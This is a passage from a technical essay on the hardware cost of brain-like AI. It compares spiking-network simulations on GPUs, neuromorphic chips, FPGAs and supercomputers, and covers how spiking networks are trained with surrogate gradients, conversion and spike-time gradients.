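If a group of 32 contains several types of neuron, the GPU runs each type's instructions in turn while the rest of the group waits. Programmers avoid this by sorting the neurons so that each type gets its own small program. But starting a program on a GPU takes a few microseconds, so starting 200 in sequence could use up most of a one-millisecond step. Merging small programs reduces this overhead, which probably explains much of the 1.4-fold gain from compiling in Qin's tests.

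Having many different parts slows a model less as the model grows. A simulation of 86 billion neurons would have over 100 million of each type on average, more than enough to keep a GPU fully busy. The slowdown is worst for the models that researchers can build in practice, which may have dozens of different parts with only a few hundred units in each.

### Feedback loops that have to settle

A conventional image network passes its input through each layer once. Beniaguev points out that many neurons in the cortex and hippocampus excite one another in loops. To produce an answer, a model with such loops may have to run repeatedly until its activity stops changing.

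A network that settles over repeated rounds uses all its weights in each round. If the weights fill 100 GB, a B200 GPU needs at least 13 milliseconds to read them once, so 50 rounds would take at least 0.65 seconds for a single input.

Conventional language models also run in a loop, producing text one token at a time and going back through their weights for each token. Companies make this affordable by serving many users in one batch. They could batch inputs to a settling network the same way, but the network would settle sooner on some inputs than on others, so the GPU would either keep working on finished inputs or spend time regrouping the rest.

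### Storing and reading 10^14 synapses

A rough calculation for a whole brain shows how much it matters to skip silent synapses. Suppose the brain has 10^14 synapses. Storing each in one byte would take 100 TB. NVIDIA lists the H100, an older GPU than the B200, as having 80 GB of memory and 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth.

| GPUs needed to… | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| store every synapse | 1,250 | 560 |
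| read every synapse each millisecond | 29,850 | 13,000 |
| read only the active synapses, at one spike a second per neuron | 30 | 13 |

Reading every synapse takes 10^17 bytes a second, while reading only the active ones takes 10^14. If the GPUs skip the inactive synapses, storage determines how many GPUs are needed. The 1,250 H100s that hold the synapses would use 2.4% of their combined bandwidth to read the active ones. They would draw up to 875 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts.

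The example understates the demands on GPUs because it ignores the neurons themselves. Reading and writing 86 billion four-byte voltages every millisecond takes 690 TB/s, the bandwidth of about 205 H100s and nearly seven times what the active synapses need. The example also leaves out the addresses that a sparse network must store to record which neuron each synapse leads to. At four bytes per address, the storage grows fivefold and fills the memory of 6,250 H100s.

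Scattered access also increases the bandwidth needed to read weights. If the GPU had to fetch a 32-byte block to get each one-byte weight, reading the active synapses would require the bandwidth of about 950 H100s rather than 30. The machines already required for storage could still supply that bandwidth. Learning would add more traffic, because the GPU would have to write changed weights back. It would also require more storage if each synapse kept a record of its recent activity.

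The GPUs would also have to exchange spikes. If the model were spread over 1,250 H100s, each would hold 69 million neurons. At one spike per neuron per second, those neurons would send about 69,000 spikes in each one-millisecond step. At four bytes per spike, sending all of them to every other GPU would take 344 GB/s in each direction per GPU. NVIDIA rates the H100's direct links at 900 GB/s, but a standard server joins only four or eight GPUs, and the networks between servers are slower. Keeping strongly connected neurons on the same GPU would greatly cut the traffic, but all 1,250 GPUs would still have to exchange spikes a thousand times a second, and the slowest would hold up the rest.

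Neuromorphic chips have this problem too. The cores of Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic research chip, also wait for one another between steps. Timcheck and colleagues found that with a simple rectangular arrangement of the chip's cores, the time to run a layer can grow faster than the layer itself, because too many messages use the same links.

### Learning from one stream of experience

A model that has to learn as an animal does, from a single life and from each moment before the next, can't use the large batches that GPUs depend on. With a batch of one, a B200 does about two operations for each two-byte weight it reads, so it reaches 0.3% of its 16-bit matrix speed.

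Serving a brain-like model to many users would also be expensive if each user's copy kept learning separately. Companies can batch requests from many users today because they all share one set of weights. Copies that learned separately would have different weights, and the GPU would have to read each set separately.

Developers could reduce the problem by saving experiences and learning from them later in batches, or by pooling the experience of many copies. Both methods delay learning, which may be acceptable only for some tasks. Either way, spiking networks are hard to train on long streams. *Sequence-SOD* (2026), which presents a spiking object detector for event cameras, notes that standard training works back through every time step of a sequence, and *Spatio-Temporal Decoupled Learning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows that memory use grows with each step.

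### What richer neurons cost

All these figures assume simple neurons. The seven-layer network that Carlsmith used for his high estimate came from a study of how complicated one real neuron is. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published the final version of the study in 2021, and Beniaguev's thesis reprints it.

"Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks" tested how large an artificial network must be to predict when a simulated neuron fires. For an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, a network with a single hidden unit, given 80 milliseconds of input, predicted the spikes almost perfectly. The paper then simulated more than 200 hours of activity in a detailed model of a large cortical neuron from a rat. Predicting that neuron's spikes to the millisecond took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each and 153 milliseconds of input. Other networks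 with five to eight layers also worked.

NMDA receptors, which account for most of this complexity, respond to the local voltage as well as to input at their own synapse. Nearby synapses therefore affect one another for tens of milliseconds.

The seven-layer network has about 10 million parameters. One multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, the figure Carlsmith used. This work suits a GPU better than simple spiking neurons do, because the arithmetic is dense and, if all neurons of one type could share the same network, the GPU would reuse each weight millions of times. But each neuron needs so much arithmetic that a B200 could run only about 110,000 of them in real time.

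In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) argued that Beniaguev's network was large because it has no memory and must compute its output from a long record of past inputs. They designed a unit that keeps about 20 slowly fading memory values and updates them as input arrives. It reached the same standard of spike prediction with 53,000 parameters. A version that first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendrite's branches do, needed about 8,000.

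By the same arithmetic, a model with 8,000 parameters needs 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. About 600 B200s could do that at 16 bits if they reached their rated speed. The estimate based on the seven-layer network is more than a thousand times higher, though both models imitate the same cell equally well, and this considerably weakens the case for 10^21 FLOP/s.

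Memory bandwidth could still be a bottleneck. If every neuron had its own 8,000 one-byte parameters, reading them all each millisecond would take the memory bandwidth of about 90,000 B200s. Neurons would have to share most of their parameters with others of their type to bring the number of GPUs back down to hundreds.

More complex neurons might also be worth the extra computation. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks from similar units and varied how complex each unit was. The tasks included adding two spoken digits encoded as spikes and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text. For a fixed number of parameters, the best networks fell between the extremes of many simple neurons and a few very complex ones. On the text task, quadrupling the main layer's parameters changed the best design from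 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25.

The study compared networks by parameter count because networks of equal size can take very different amounts of time on a GPU. But units of intermediate complexity also performed best when it compared networks by GPU time. That is some evidence against the idea that GPUs always favour the simplest units, though all the main results come from one family of networks.

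Byrnes expects programmers to replace such neurons with a simpler algorithm. In *Comments on “The Singularity is Nowhere Near”* (2021), his reply to Dettmers, he gives the example of rhythms. The brain produces them with circuits that neuroscientists have struggled to understand for generations, while a programmer can write a sine function in one line. In his favourite theory of what dendrites do, they largely compute simple ANDs and ORs. For instance, a cluster of synapses might have to be active together (AND), while any one such cluster could trigger the branch (OR).

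Byrnes also argues that people can learn rocket engineering even though our ancestors never practised it, so the brain must learn it with general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur. He finds it hard to believe that such a general method could also be impossibly intricate, though he concedes that this is intuition and not a rigorous argument.

### Two vision models that stayed small

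Byrnes accepts that today's brain-like algorithms need a lot of computing power. One of his examples is Dileep George's brain-inspired vision model, which worked on handwritten digits and on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. As of 2021, nobody had applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million images in 20,000 categories.

Randall O'Reilly's model covered other aspects of human vision. Its test set had about 1,000 short films, each with eight frames of 256 by 256 pixels, in 100 categories. Training took about 24 hours on 512 processor nodes of a campus supercomputer, or some 12,000 node-hours for around 8,000 frames.

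Byrnes concluded that the two models were not much evidence either way about what brain-like AI would cost after industrial investment. Researchers had probably not yet found the variations that would make these algorithms faster, nobody had designed chips for them, and few people had tuned the programs for existing hardware. Conventional networks had benefited from all three kinds of work. In December 2025 he added that he no longer endorsed many details in the section of the post containing these examples, though he had become more confident in his criticism of Dettmers's number.

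His caution seems right. The cases show that two ambitious models required a lot of resources from small research groups, but not how much of that was due to unsuitable hardware and how much to immature software.

### Brain-inspired designs that fit GPUs

Some researchers have changed their models to suit the hardware, most often by leaving time out of the model. The largest example is SpikingBrain, a pair of language models that Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They converted an existing conventional model, Qwen2.5-7B, into versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, using less than 2% of the computation that training from scratch would have needed.

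Pan and colleagues rejected the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron because its behaviour over time makes large models slower and less stable to train. Their neuron has no leak, and its threshold adjusts to the size of its input. It converts that input into a whole-number spike count in a single step. On a GPU, this count passes to the next layer as an ordinary integer. In this form, the neuron carries no voltage forward and is very close to a unit in a quantised network, which is a conventional network that stores its values in a few bits.

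Special hardware could expand the counts back into spike trains, in which about 69% of the values would be zeros. A GPU would gain almost nothing from those zeros, because if they were randomly placed, fewer than one group of 32 values in 100,000 would be all zeros. SpikingBrain-7B starts answering inputs of 4 million tokens (pieces of text) more than 100 times faster than a conventional model, but this is because it uses less computation to relate each token to earlier ones, using a method that doesn't depend on spikes.

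*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), from the company Pathway, presents another brain-inspired language model, BDH, and a separate version for GPUs, BDH-GPU. Unlike earlier spiking detectors, Sequence-SOD keeps its neurons' state from one sample to the next, but it groups the camera's events into 25-millisecond steps. This discards the timing of events within each step, although precise timing is one of the main attractions of an event camera.

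Qin measured how this kind of compromise affects speed and accuracy. Qin's method adds up the spikes from several time steps, with less weight on older ones, and then runs one convolution on the total instead of one for every step. For handwritten digits, merging 16 steps at a time made training 13.8 times faster and raised accuracy from 97.2% to 98.8%. The time steps in that task were only repeated random samples of a still picture, so adding them up removed noise.

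On event-camera recordings of hand gestures, merging time steps just two at a time lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 91.3%. A version that shared convolutions between steps but updated the neurons at every step kept accuracy at 95.1% and made training only 1.2 times faster. The large speedups came on still images, which a conventional network could have processed without time steps.

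## Brain simulations on supercomputers, GPUs and neuromorphic chips

Researchers have run models of brain circuits on CPUs, GPUs and neuromorphic hardware, so they can measure the computing resources that brain-like computation needs as well as estimate them. Most of these runs are hard to compare because both the circuit and the machine differ. The main exception is a model of a small patch of cortex that many groups have used as a benchmark.

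### The cortical microcircuit

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published the model in 2014. It contains all the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, usually updated every 0.1 milliseconds. Ten seconds of simulated activity produce about 2.5 million spikes, an average of 3.2 per neuron per second. These spikes cause about 9.6 billion synaptic events, each of which is the delivery of one spike through one synapse.

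The model is a demanding test because its neurons have as many synapses as real ones. According to *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), larger brain networks are less densely connected, which makes them easier to simulate for their size.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the results published between 2018 and 2023. A run counted only if its spikes had the same statistics as reference data. The table gives a selection of these results. NEST and GeNN are simulation programs. CsNN and neuroAIx, which Senk and colleagues class as neuromorphic, run on clusters of FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture.

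| Year | System | Seconds of computing per simulated second | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST, 24 Intel CPUs | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | GeNN, one V100 GPU | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | GeNN, one Titan RTX GPU | 0.70 | not published |
| 2022 | NEST, 4 AMD CPUs | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | CsNN, 345 FPGAs | 0.25 | 0.28 |
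| 2023 | GeNN, one RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic machine made of many small processors and designed to run in real time. In 2018 it ran the model 20 times slower than that because the neurons were poorly distributed over the processors. Better software brought the same type of chip up to real time in 2019, and it held the speed record until a GPU passed it in 2021. By 2023 a single gaming GPU ran the model almost four times faster than SpiNNaker and used an eighth of the energy.

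Among the systems in the table, neuroAIx was the fastest and most energy-efficient. It ran the model over five times faster than the RTX 4090 but used only about a third less energy. Its input was also simpler, since it used a constant current while the GPU had to generate random spikes.

SpiNNaker's age explains some of its disadvantage. Its manufacturing process dates from the 130-nanometre generation, while the RTX 4090 is a 5-nanometre chip. Senk and colleagues calculate that SpiNNaker's design would beat recent CPUs and GPUs if it had improved as much as they did with each chip generation. This assumes that software could use all the extra transistors and that power per unit of chip area would stay constant. The second assumption has been increasingly unrealistic since the 65-nanometre generation. SpiNNaker's successor, a 22-nanometre chip, should be about ten times more efficient, but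 the comparison has no result for it.

The time needed to start programs on a GPU also limits simulation speed, and faster arithmetic won't remove that limit. GeNN starts four small programs for every time step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The four starts take at least 10 microseconds for every 100 microseconds of simulated time, so the simulation can't run much more than ten times faster than real time. The neuroAIx cluster already runs twenty times faster than real time. Such speeds are useful for studying learning, which can take hours in animals.

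Energy per synaptic event depends heavily on how researchers use a machine. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) cites earlier SpiNNaker measurements of 0.02 and 0.11 microjoules, but 5.9 microjoules for the 2018 microcircuit run (Senk and colleagues list 4.4). The 2018 run spread few neurons over many chips and kept the chips on for 20 times as long, so each event's share of the machine's idle power was much larger.

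The brain uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules per synaptic event, which makes neuroAIx at least 60,000 times less efficient. A human brain whose neurons fire an average of one spike a second has 10^14 synaptic events a second, and simulating them at the RTX 4090's 0.074 microjoules per event would take 7.4 megawatts. BrainScaleS, a machine with an analogue circuit for each neuron, uses 0.012 microjoules per event and runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but so far it can hold only a smaller version of the microcircuit.

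### The fruit-fly brain on Loihi 2 and on one FPGA

The microcircuit's connections are random within statistical rules. Real wiring is less regular, and a few neurons have far more connections than the rest. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) tested a neuromorphic chip on the measured wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and merged the synapses that joined the same two neurons, which left 15 million connections.

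Memory was the main difficulty. Each core of Loihi 2 has only 128 kilobytes for synapses, and one fly neuron receives input from 10,356 others. Many of a neuron's inputs have equal weights, so the team stored one entry for each distinct weight instead of one for each input. The longest list shrank to 165 entries, and the whole brain fitted on 12 chips. But with this method, a neuron that fires has to send a separate message to every target, and the weights can never change.

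In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, and activity spread to a few hundred others. They then made all neurons fire randomly at higher rates. The table compares Loihi 2 with Brian 2, a standard simulation program for CPUs.

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Loihi 2, seconds per simulated second | Brian 2, seconds per simulated second | Speedup |
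|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 0.054 | 4.4 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 10.1 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 10.7 | 11 |
| 40 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 2.4 |

Loihi 2's advantage therefore depends on most neurons being silent, as they are in a brain. Wang and colleagues also report a 350-fold speedup, but in that run Loihi 2's time steps were ten times longer than Brian 2's. They did not compare it with a GPU or publish energy figures, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neuromorphic chip is the best machine for this job.

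A year later, *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) ran a larger fly network on one low-cost FPGA. The network covers the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. Simulating 100 milliseconds of activity took 87 milliseconds on average, but 108 when the input was a continuous all-white image.

The neurons' states did not fit on the chip, and moving them to and from outside memory at every step would have taken nearly seven times the available bandwidth, so Ye compressed each state from 41 bits to 24. The program also saves memory when a neuron fires by queueing one short record instead of one for each of up to 11,200 targets. It looks up the targets only when the spike is due to arrive. Only about 42% of spikes exactly matched those of the uncompressed model, but average firing rates hardly changed.

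### Recomputing connections instead of storing them

For larger networks, the list of synapses takes up most of the memory. If the connections are random, a program can regenerate them when needed instead of storing them, a method called procedural connectivity. A pseudo-random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. Suppose each neuron connects to 1,000 others at random. When neuron 52 fires, the program uses 52 as the seed, generates the neuron's 1,000 targets and weights, delivers the spike and discards the list. It generates the same list again the next time neuron 52 fires.

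James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex used this method in 2021 to simulate a macaque's visual cortex on one Titan RTX GPU. According to NVIDIA, the model had 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and had previously needed a supercomputer. The GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory, or about one byte per synapse, which is too little to store both a weight and a target. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the same size with every synapse stored, which ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 V100 GPUs.

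Procedural connectivity suits GPUs because it replaces memory traffic with arithmetic, which they have plenty of capacity for. But a program still has to store measured connectomes, like the fly's, and learned weights, because it cannot regenerate them from a short rule or a random seed.

### From the mouse cortex to the human brain

The largest detailed simulation is of a mouse's cortex. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and presented it in November 2025. It has about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and, according to RIKEN's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), 86 interconnected regions. Each neuron is a tree of many compartments, and the program calculates the voltage and the flow of charged atoms in each compartment. Liarokapis (2025) reports in *Simulation of How Brain Works* that one second of activity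 took about 32 seconds to simulate.

The run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes and an estimated 7.3×10^15 FLOP/s. If that figure and the 32 seconds describe the same run, each neuron needed about 2.6×10^10 operations per simulated second. At that rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take 2×10^21 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's figure for giving every neuron a seven-layer network. The agreement supports that figure as an estimate of the computation needed to copy neurons' biophysics, but is little evidence of whether an intelligent system needs to copy it.

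Simulations with simpler neurons had exceeded the human brain's neuron count by 2012, when IBM researchers simulated 530 billion neurons on the Sequoia supercomputer, 1,542 times slower than real time. Each neuron had only 256 inputs, a limit that came from the design of IBM's TrueNorth chip. In 2024 a Chinese project called the Digital Brain simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs.

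Golosio and colleagues hope to run a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on the European supercomputer JUPITER. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of another machine, Leonardo. For larger networks, they had a few GPUs build their share of the connections without simulating any activity, then estimated how much memory the full network would need. Their paper only extrapolates to the size of the human cortex, although Futurism reported that they had demonstrated that such a network could run on JUPITER.

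In September 2026 a Chinese team simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, connected by 100 trillion synapses (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*). It ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. The team used brain scans to set how many neurons each region had and how strongly regions connected. The program drew the synapses at random and could regenerate them when needed. The neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire units, and the synapses did not learn. The main part of the run took about 50 minutes, but the paper doesn't report how long a period of brain activity it simulated, so its speed relative to real time is unknown.

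| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Simple spiking | Sequoia | 1,542 |
| Fly brain, 2025 | 140,000 | 50 million, merged into 15 million | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.05 to 5.8 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Fugaku | about 32 |
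| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 32 V100 GPUs | 15 |
| Fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 25.6 million, merged | Leaky integrate-and-fire | One FPGA | 0.87 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | LineShine | not published |

### Memory, communication and missing data

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that one GPU can now simulate an insect's whole nervous system. For mammals, it concludes that the main hardware limits are memory capacity and the connections between processors, not the speed of arithmetic.

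CerebroSim illustrates both limits. It performed 2.4×10^16 operations a second, about 1% of the rated speed of the nodes it used. The whole-brain model needed the memory of at least 4,608 nodes, 2.7 petabytes in total. Its messages averaged 357 bytes, but supercomputer networks approach full speed only with messages of several kilobytes. Sent separately, such short messages would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth, so the program bundles spikes travelling the same way. Bundling does not delay the simulation because spikes in a brain also take time to arrive.

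Dividing each network by the number of GPUs that ran it shows how much depends on storing synapses.

| Simulation | Neurons per GPU | Synapses per GPU | Individual synapses stored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual cortex, 32 V100s | 129,000 | 0.76 billion | yes |
| Random network, 1,024 A100s | 225,000 | 2.5 billion | yes |
| Macaque visual cortex, one Titan RTX | 4.1 million | 24 billion | no |
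| Digital Brain, 14,012 GPUs | 6.1 million | 3.4 billion | no |

If each A100 held as many synapses as in the random network on Leonardo, 10^14 synapses would fill about 40,000 A100s. That is several times the 6,250 H100s needed at five bytes per synapse, partly because a working simulator also has to store delays and tables for routing spikes.

Zanichelli and colleagues consider missing biological data a more fundamental barrier than hardware. No method can record every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain, even a worm's. Researchers rarely have both a wiring diagram and recordings of activity from the same individual, and most wiring diagrams lack the molecular details that would help determine each synapse's strength. Mapping is also expensive. The cost has fallen to roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae, but at that price mapping a human brain would cost $8.6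 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

The mouse simulation has the same problem. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of its creators, told GeekWire that being able to run such a simulation doesn't mean the model is complete or accurate. He thinks simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain are now technically feasible, but that making them realistic would take much more experimental data.

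### Networks that have not learned anything

Having the right number of neurons does not make a network intelligent. A language model with random weights takes as much computing to run as a trained one, but it produces gibberish. CerebroSim's synapses are similarly random, within the limits set by the brain scans. The simulation can help researchers study how activity spreads, for example in epilepsy, but nobody has shown that it can see, remember or plan.

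Diesmann, who also worked on the JUPITER project, argues that size matters in itself because "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". That may be true of their activity patterns, but it doesn't mean a large network would acquire useful abilities without learning them or inheriting them in its wiring.

An earlier version of the fly model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding when a fly tastes food, because evolution and development had already built that function into the measured wiring. But this wiring doesn't make the network good at other tasks. Ye showed the network images of handwritten digits and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the digits from the activity of 554 neurons. The classifier was right 86.9% of the time, while a similar classifier trained directly on the pixels of such images reaches about 92%. Ye used the digits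 to measure the simulation's speed and to check that compressing the neurons' states did not change the classifier's answers.

Running a network that learns would also take more computing resources than these simulations did. Senk and colleagues write that even the best software can't yet be used to study learning in networks larger than the microcircuit. In a test on a small part of the brain, regenerating synapses instead of storing them cut CerebroSim's memory use to about a third. A network with learned weights would lose that saving.

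## How spiking networks are trained

A spiking network with random synapses, like CerebroSim, needs training before it can do a task. Developers of conventional networks use gradient descent. They measure the network's error on some examples, calculate how a small increase in each weight would change the error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The standard way to calculate these effects is backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the layers.

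Standard backpropagation fails in spiking networks because a neuron's output is 0 below its voltage threshold and 1 above it. A slight change in voltage almost never changes the output, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each path from a weight to the network's output, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. A silent neuron then stays silent, because its weights are never raised.

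### Surrogate gradients

The most common remedy keeps the spike when the network runs, but treats the threshold as a smooth curve when the training program works backwards. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, gave an early introduction to the method, which replaces the true slope with a stand-in, or surrogate. Castagnetti, Pegatoquet and Miramond (2025), in *All in One Timestep*, take theirs from the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

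σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αx))

surrogate slope = α · σ(x) · (1 − σ(x))

Here x is the neuron's voltage minus its threshold, and α sets how steep the curve is.

The neuron in the earlier example has a threshold of 1 and weights of 0.6 for neuron A and 0.3 for neuron B. If A and B both fire, its voltage rises from zero to 0.9 and it does not fire. Suppose a spike would have reduced the network's error, so that the error's slope with respect to the spike is −1. If training used the spike's true slope, which is zero, neither weight would change. With α = 4, the surrogate slope at x = −0.1 is 0.96, which gives each weight a gradient of −0.96. At a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds 0.096 to both weights. The next time A and B fire together, the voltage reaches 1.09 and the neuron fires.

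If A had been silent, its weight would not have changed, because the gradient is also multiplied by the arriving spike. Eshraghian and colleagues explain that a surrogate lets errors pass back through silent neurons, but that a weight still changes only if there is spiking activity.

The theory behind surrogate gradients is incomplete. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) finds a sound basis for them in networks whose neurons fire at random, with a probability that depends on voltage. In these networks, the surrogate slope is the slope of that probability. But surrogate gradients are generally not the gradient of any substitute error function, so following them is not guaranteed to lead to a minimum. They still work well in practice. *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods,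 reports that results depend little on the exact shape of the surrogate curve, though badly scaled slopes can make training unstable.

### Why training memory grows with the number of time steps

A neuron's voltage carries over from one step to the next, so a weight can affect the error through every later step. The program therefore runs the network forward for all T steps and then works back through them, a procedure called backpropagation through time. The backward pass uses the surrogate slope at each step, which depends on the voltage at that step. The program has to store all those voltages during the forward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to T.

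The paper on *STEP*, a testing platform for spiking transformers, reports 14 million neurons in one network with 30 million parameters (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, calculate how each part of an input relates to the others. At four bytes per voltage, storing the neurons' voltages takes 56 megabytes per image per step. The last column uses 24 images per GPU, the batch size Shen and colleagues used to train a network of this type.

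| Time steps | Voltages for one image | Voltages for 24 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 4 | 0.2 GB | 5.4 GB |
| 100 | 5.6 GB | 134 GB |
| 1,000 | 56 GB | 1,344 GB |

One second of activity takes a thousand one-millisecond steps, and storing the neurons' voltages at every step would fill the memory of more than seven B200s. Training needs even more memory because the program also stores spikes and other intermediate values. *Scaling Spike-driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a spiking version of the image network ResNet-19 that needs about 20 times the memory of the conventional version at only ten time steps.

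Neuromorphic chips can run the finished network, but they have little memory for this kind of training. Storing the voltages for one image over four steps would fill the synapse memory of 1,750 Loihi 2 cores. Developers usually train on GPUs and copy the weights to the chip. Caviglia and colleagues describe a robot controller, PopSAN, which was trained with the help of a second, conventional network that scored its actions. After training, the developers discarded the second network and ran only the spiking part on Loihi.

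### Converting a conventional network

In conversion, developers train a conventional network without spikes, then replace its units with spiking neurons whose spike rates represent the original outputs. For example, a neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 that receives an input of 0.37 at every step fires once in 4 steps, a rate of 0.25. It fires 5 times in 16 steps (0.31) and 23 times in 64 steps (0.36). The rate gets closer to 0.37 as the number of steps grows.

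Over T steps, a neuron can fire between 0 and T times, so its rate has only T + 1 possible values. At T = 4 it has five, and matching the 256 values of an 8-bit number would take 255 steps. The rate also can't exceed one spike per step, which cuts off large values. Uneven timing causes further errors. If positive inputs arrive early, a neuron may fire before the negative inputs that should have kept it silent, and those later inputs can't cancel the spike.

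Caviglia and colleagues report that the first conversions of deep networks for ImageNet needed up to about 2,500 steps. Later methods needed as few as four because they trained the conventional network with no more output levels than the spiking version can express. Accuracy with few steps still varies widely. *Reducing ANN-SNN Conversion Error via Residual Membrane Potential Alignment* (2026) reports 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet at 16 steps with VGG-16, an image network whose conventional versions score 72% to 75%. *Temporal Predictive Coding for Training-Free ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (Liu, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that the accuracy of ResNet-34, another image network, falls from 76.4% to 58.9% at 32 steps and recovers to 74.1% at 64.

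Liu and colleagues reduce the number of steps by giving up the all-or-nothing spike. For transformers, their neurons can stay silent or send any of eight positive or eight negative values, or about four bits per step. *One-Timestep is Enough* (2025) reaches 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet in a single step with a large network called EVA. With only one step, the network is hard to distinguish from a quantised one, as with SpikingBrain.

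Conversion needs no more training memory than a conventional network, and sometimes no new training. *Training-Free ANN-to-SNN Conversion for High-Performance Spiking Transformer* (2025) reports 85.3% accuracy on ImageNet after converting an existing vision transformer. The converted network can run on a neuromorphic chip that supports its neurons, but conversion gives it no way to keep learning there. Caviglia and colleagues add that a converted network never learns to use spike timing and tends to lose more accuracy on data from event cameras.

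*Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks* (Oh and Lee, 2026) shows that conversion can at least handle continuous streams efficiently. Oh and Lee prove that leaky neurons keep following the conventional network's output as the input changes, because each step closes a fixed fraction of the gap. Without a leak, that fraction shrinks over time, and after a few video frames the neurons hardly respond. Their networks keep their voltages between frames and need few steps when successive frames are similar. They use ordinary binary spikes, which suit standard digital chips. But each one copies a conventional network that processes every frame separately, so the method does not answer the objection about timing.

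### Exact gradients from spike times

As a neuron's input weights change, the time of its spike usually shifts smoothly, although the spike can appear or disappear abruptly. For example, a neuron without a leak that gains w volts per millisecond reaches a threshold of 1 volt after 1/w milliseconds. At w = 0.5 this takes 2 milliseconds, and the slope of the spike time with respect to w is −4, so raising w by 0.01 brings the spike forward by about 0.04 milliseconds. This slope is exact, so training can use it without a surrogate. SpikeProp used this idea in 2002, but Caviglia and colleagues note that the method was very sensitive to the starting weights and to neurons falling silent.

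Timo Wunderlich and Christian Pehle published a more general method, EventProp, in 2021. Between spikes, the neurons' voltages follow smooth equations. EventProp runs a matching set of equations backwards in time and makes a correction at each recorded spike. It stores the time of each spike and a few values for it, but not the voltages between spikes. For a neuron that fires once in 1,000 steps, it stores one record instead of 1,000 voltages.

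The gradient is exact only as long as no spike appears or disappears. A silent neuron has no spike time to differentiate, so EventProp provides no gradient to make it start firing, whereas a surrogate would. Wunderlich and Pehle reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, and later work has mostly used small tasks such as recognising spoken words. In 2024, Gabriel Béna and colleagues ran the training itself on SpiNNaker2, using the toy problem of classifying points in a drawing of the yin-yang symbol.

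### Learning rules that work at the synapse

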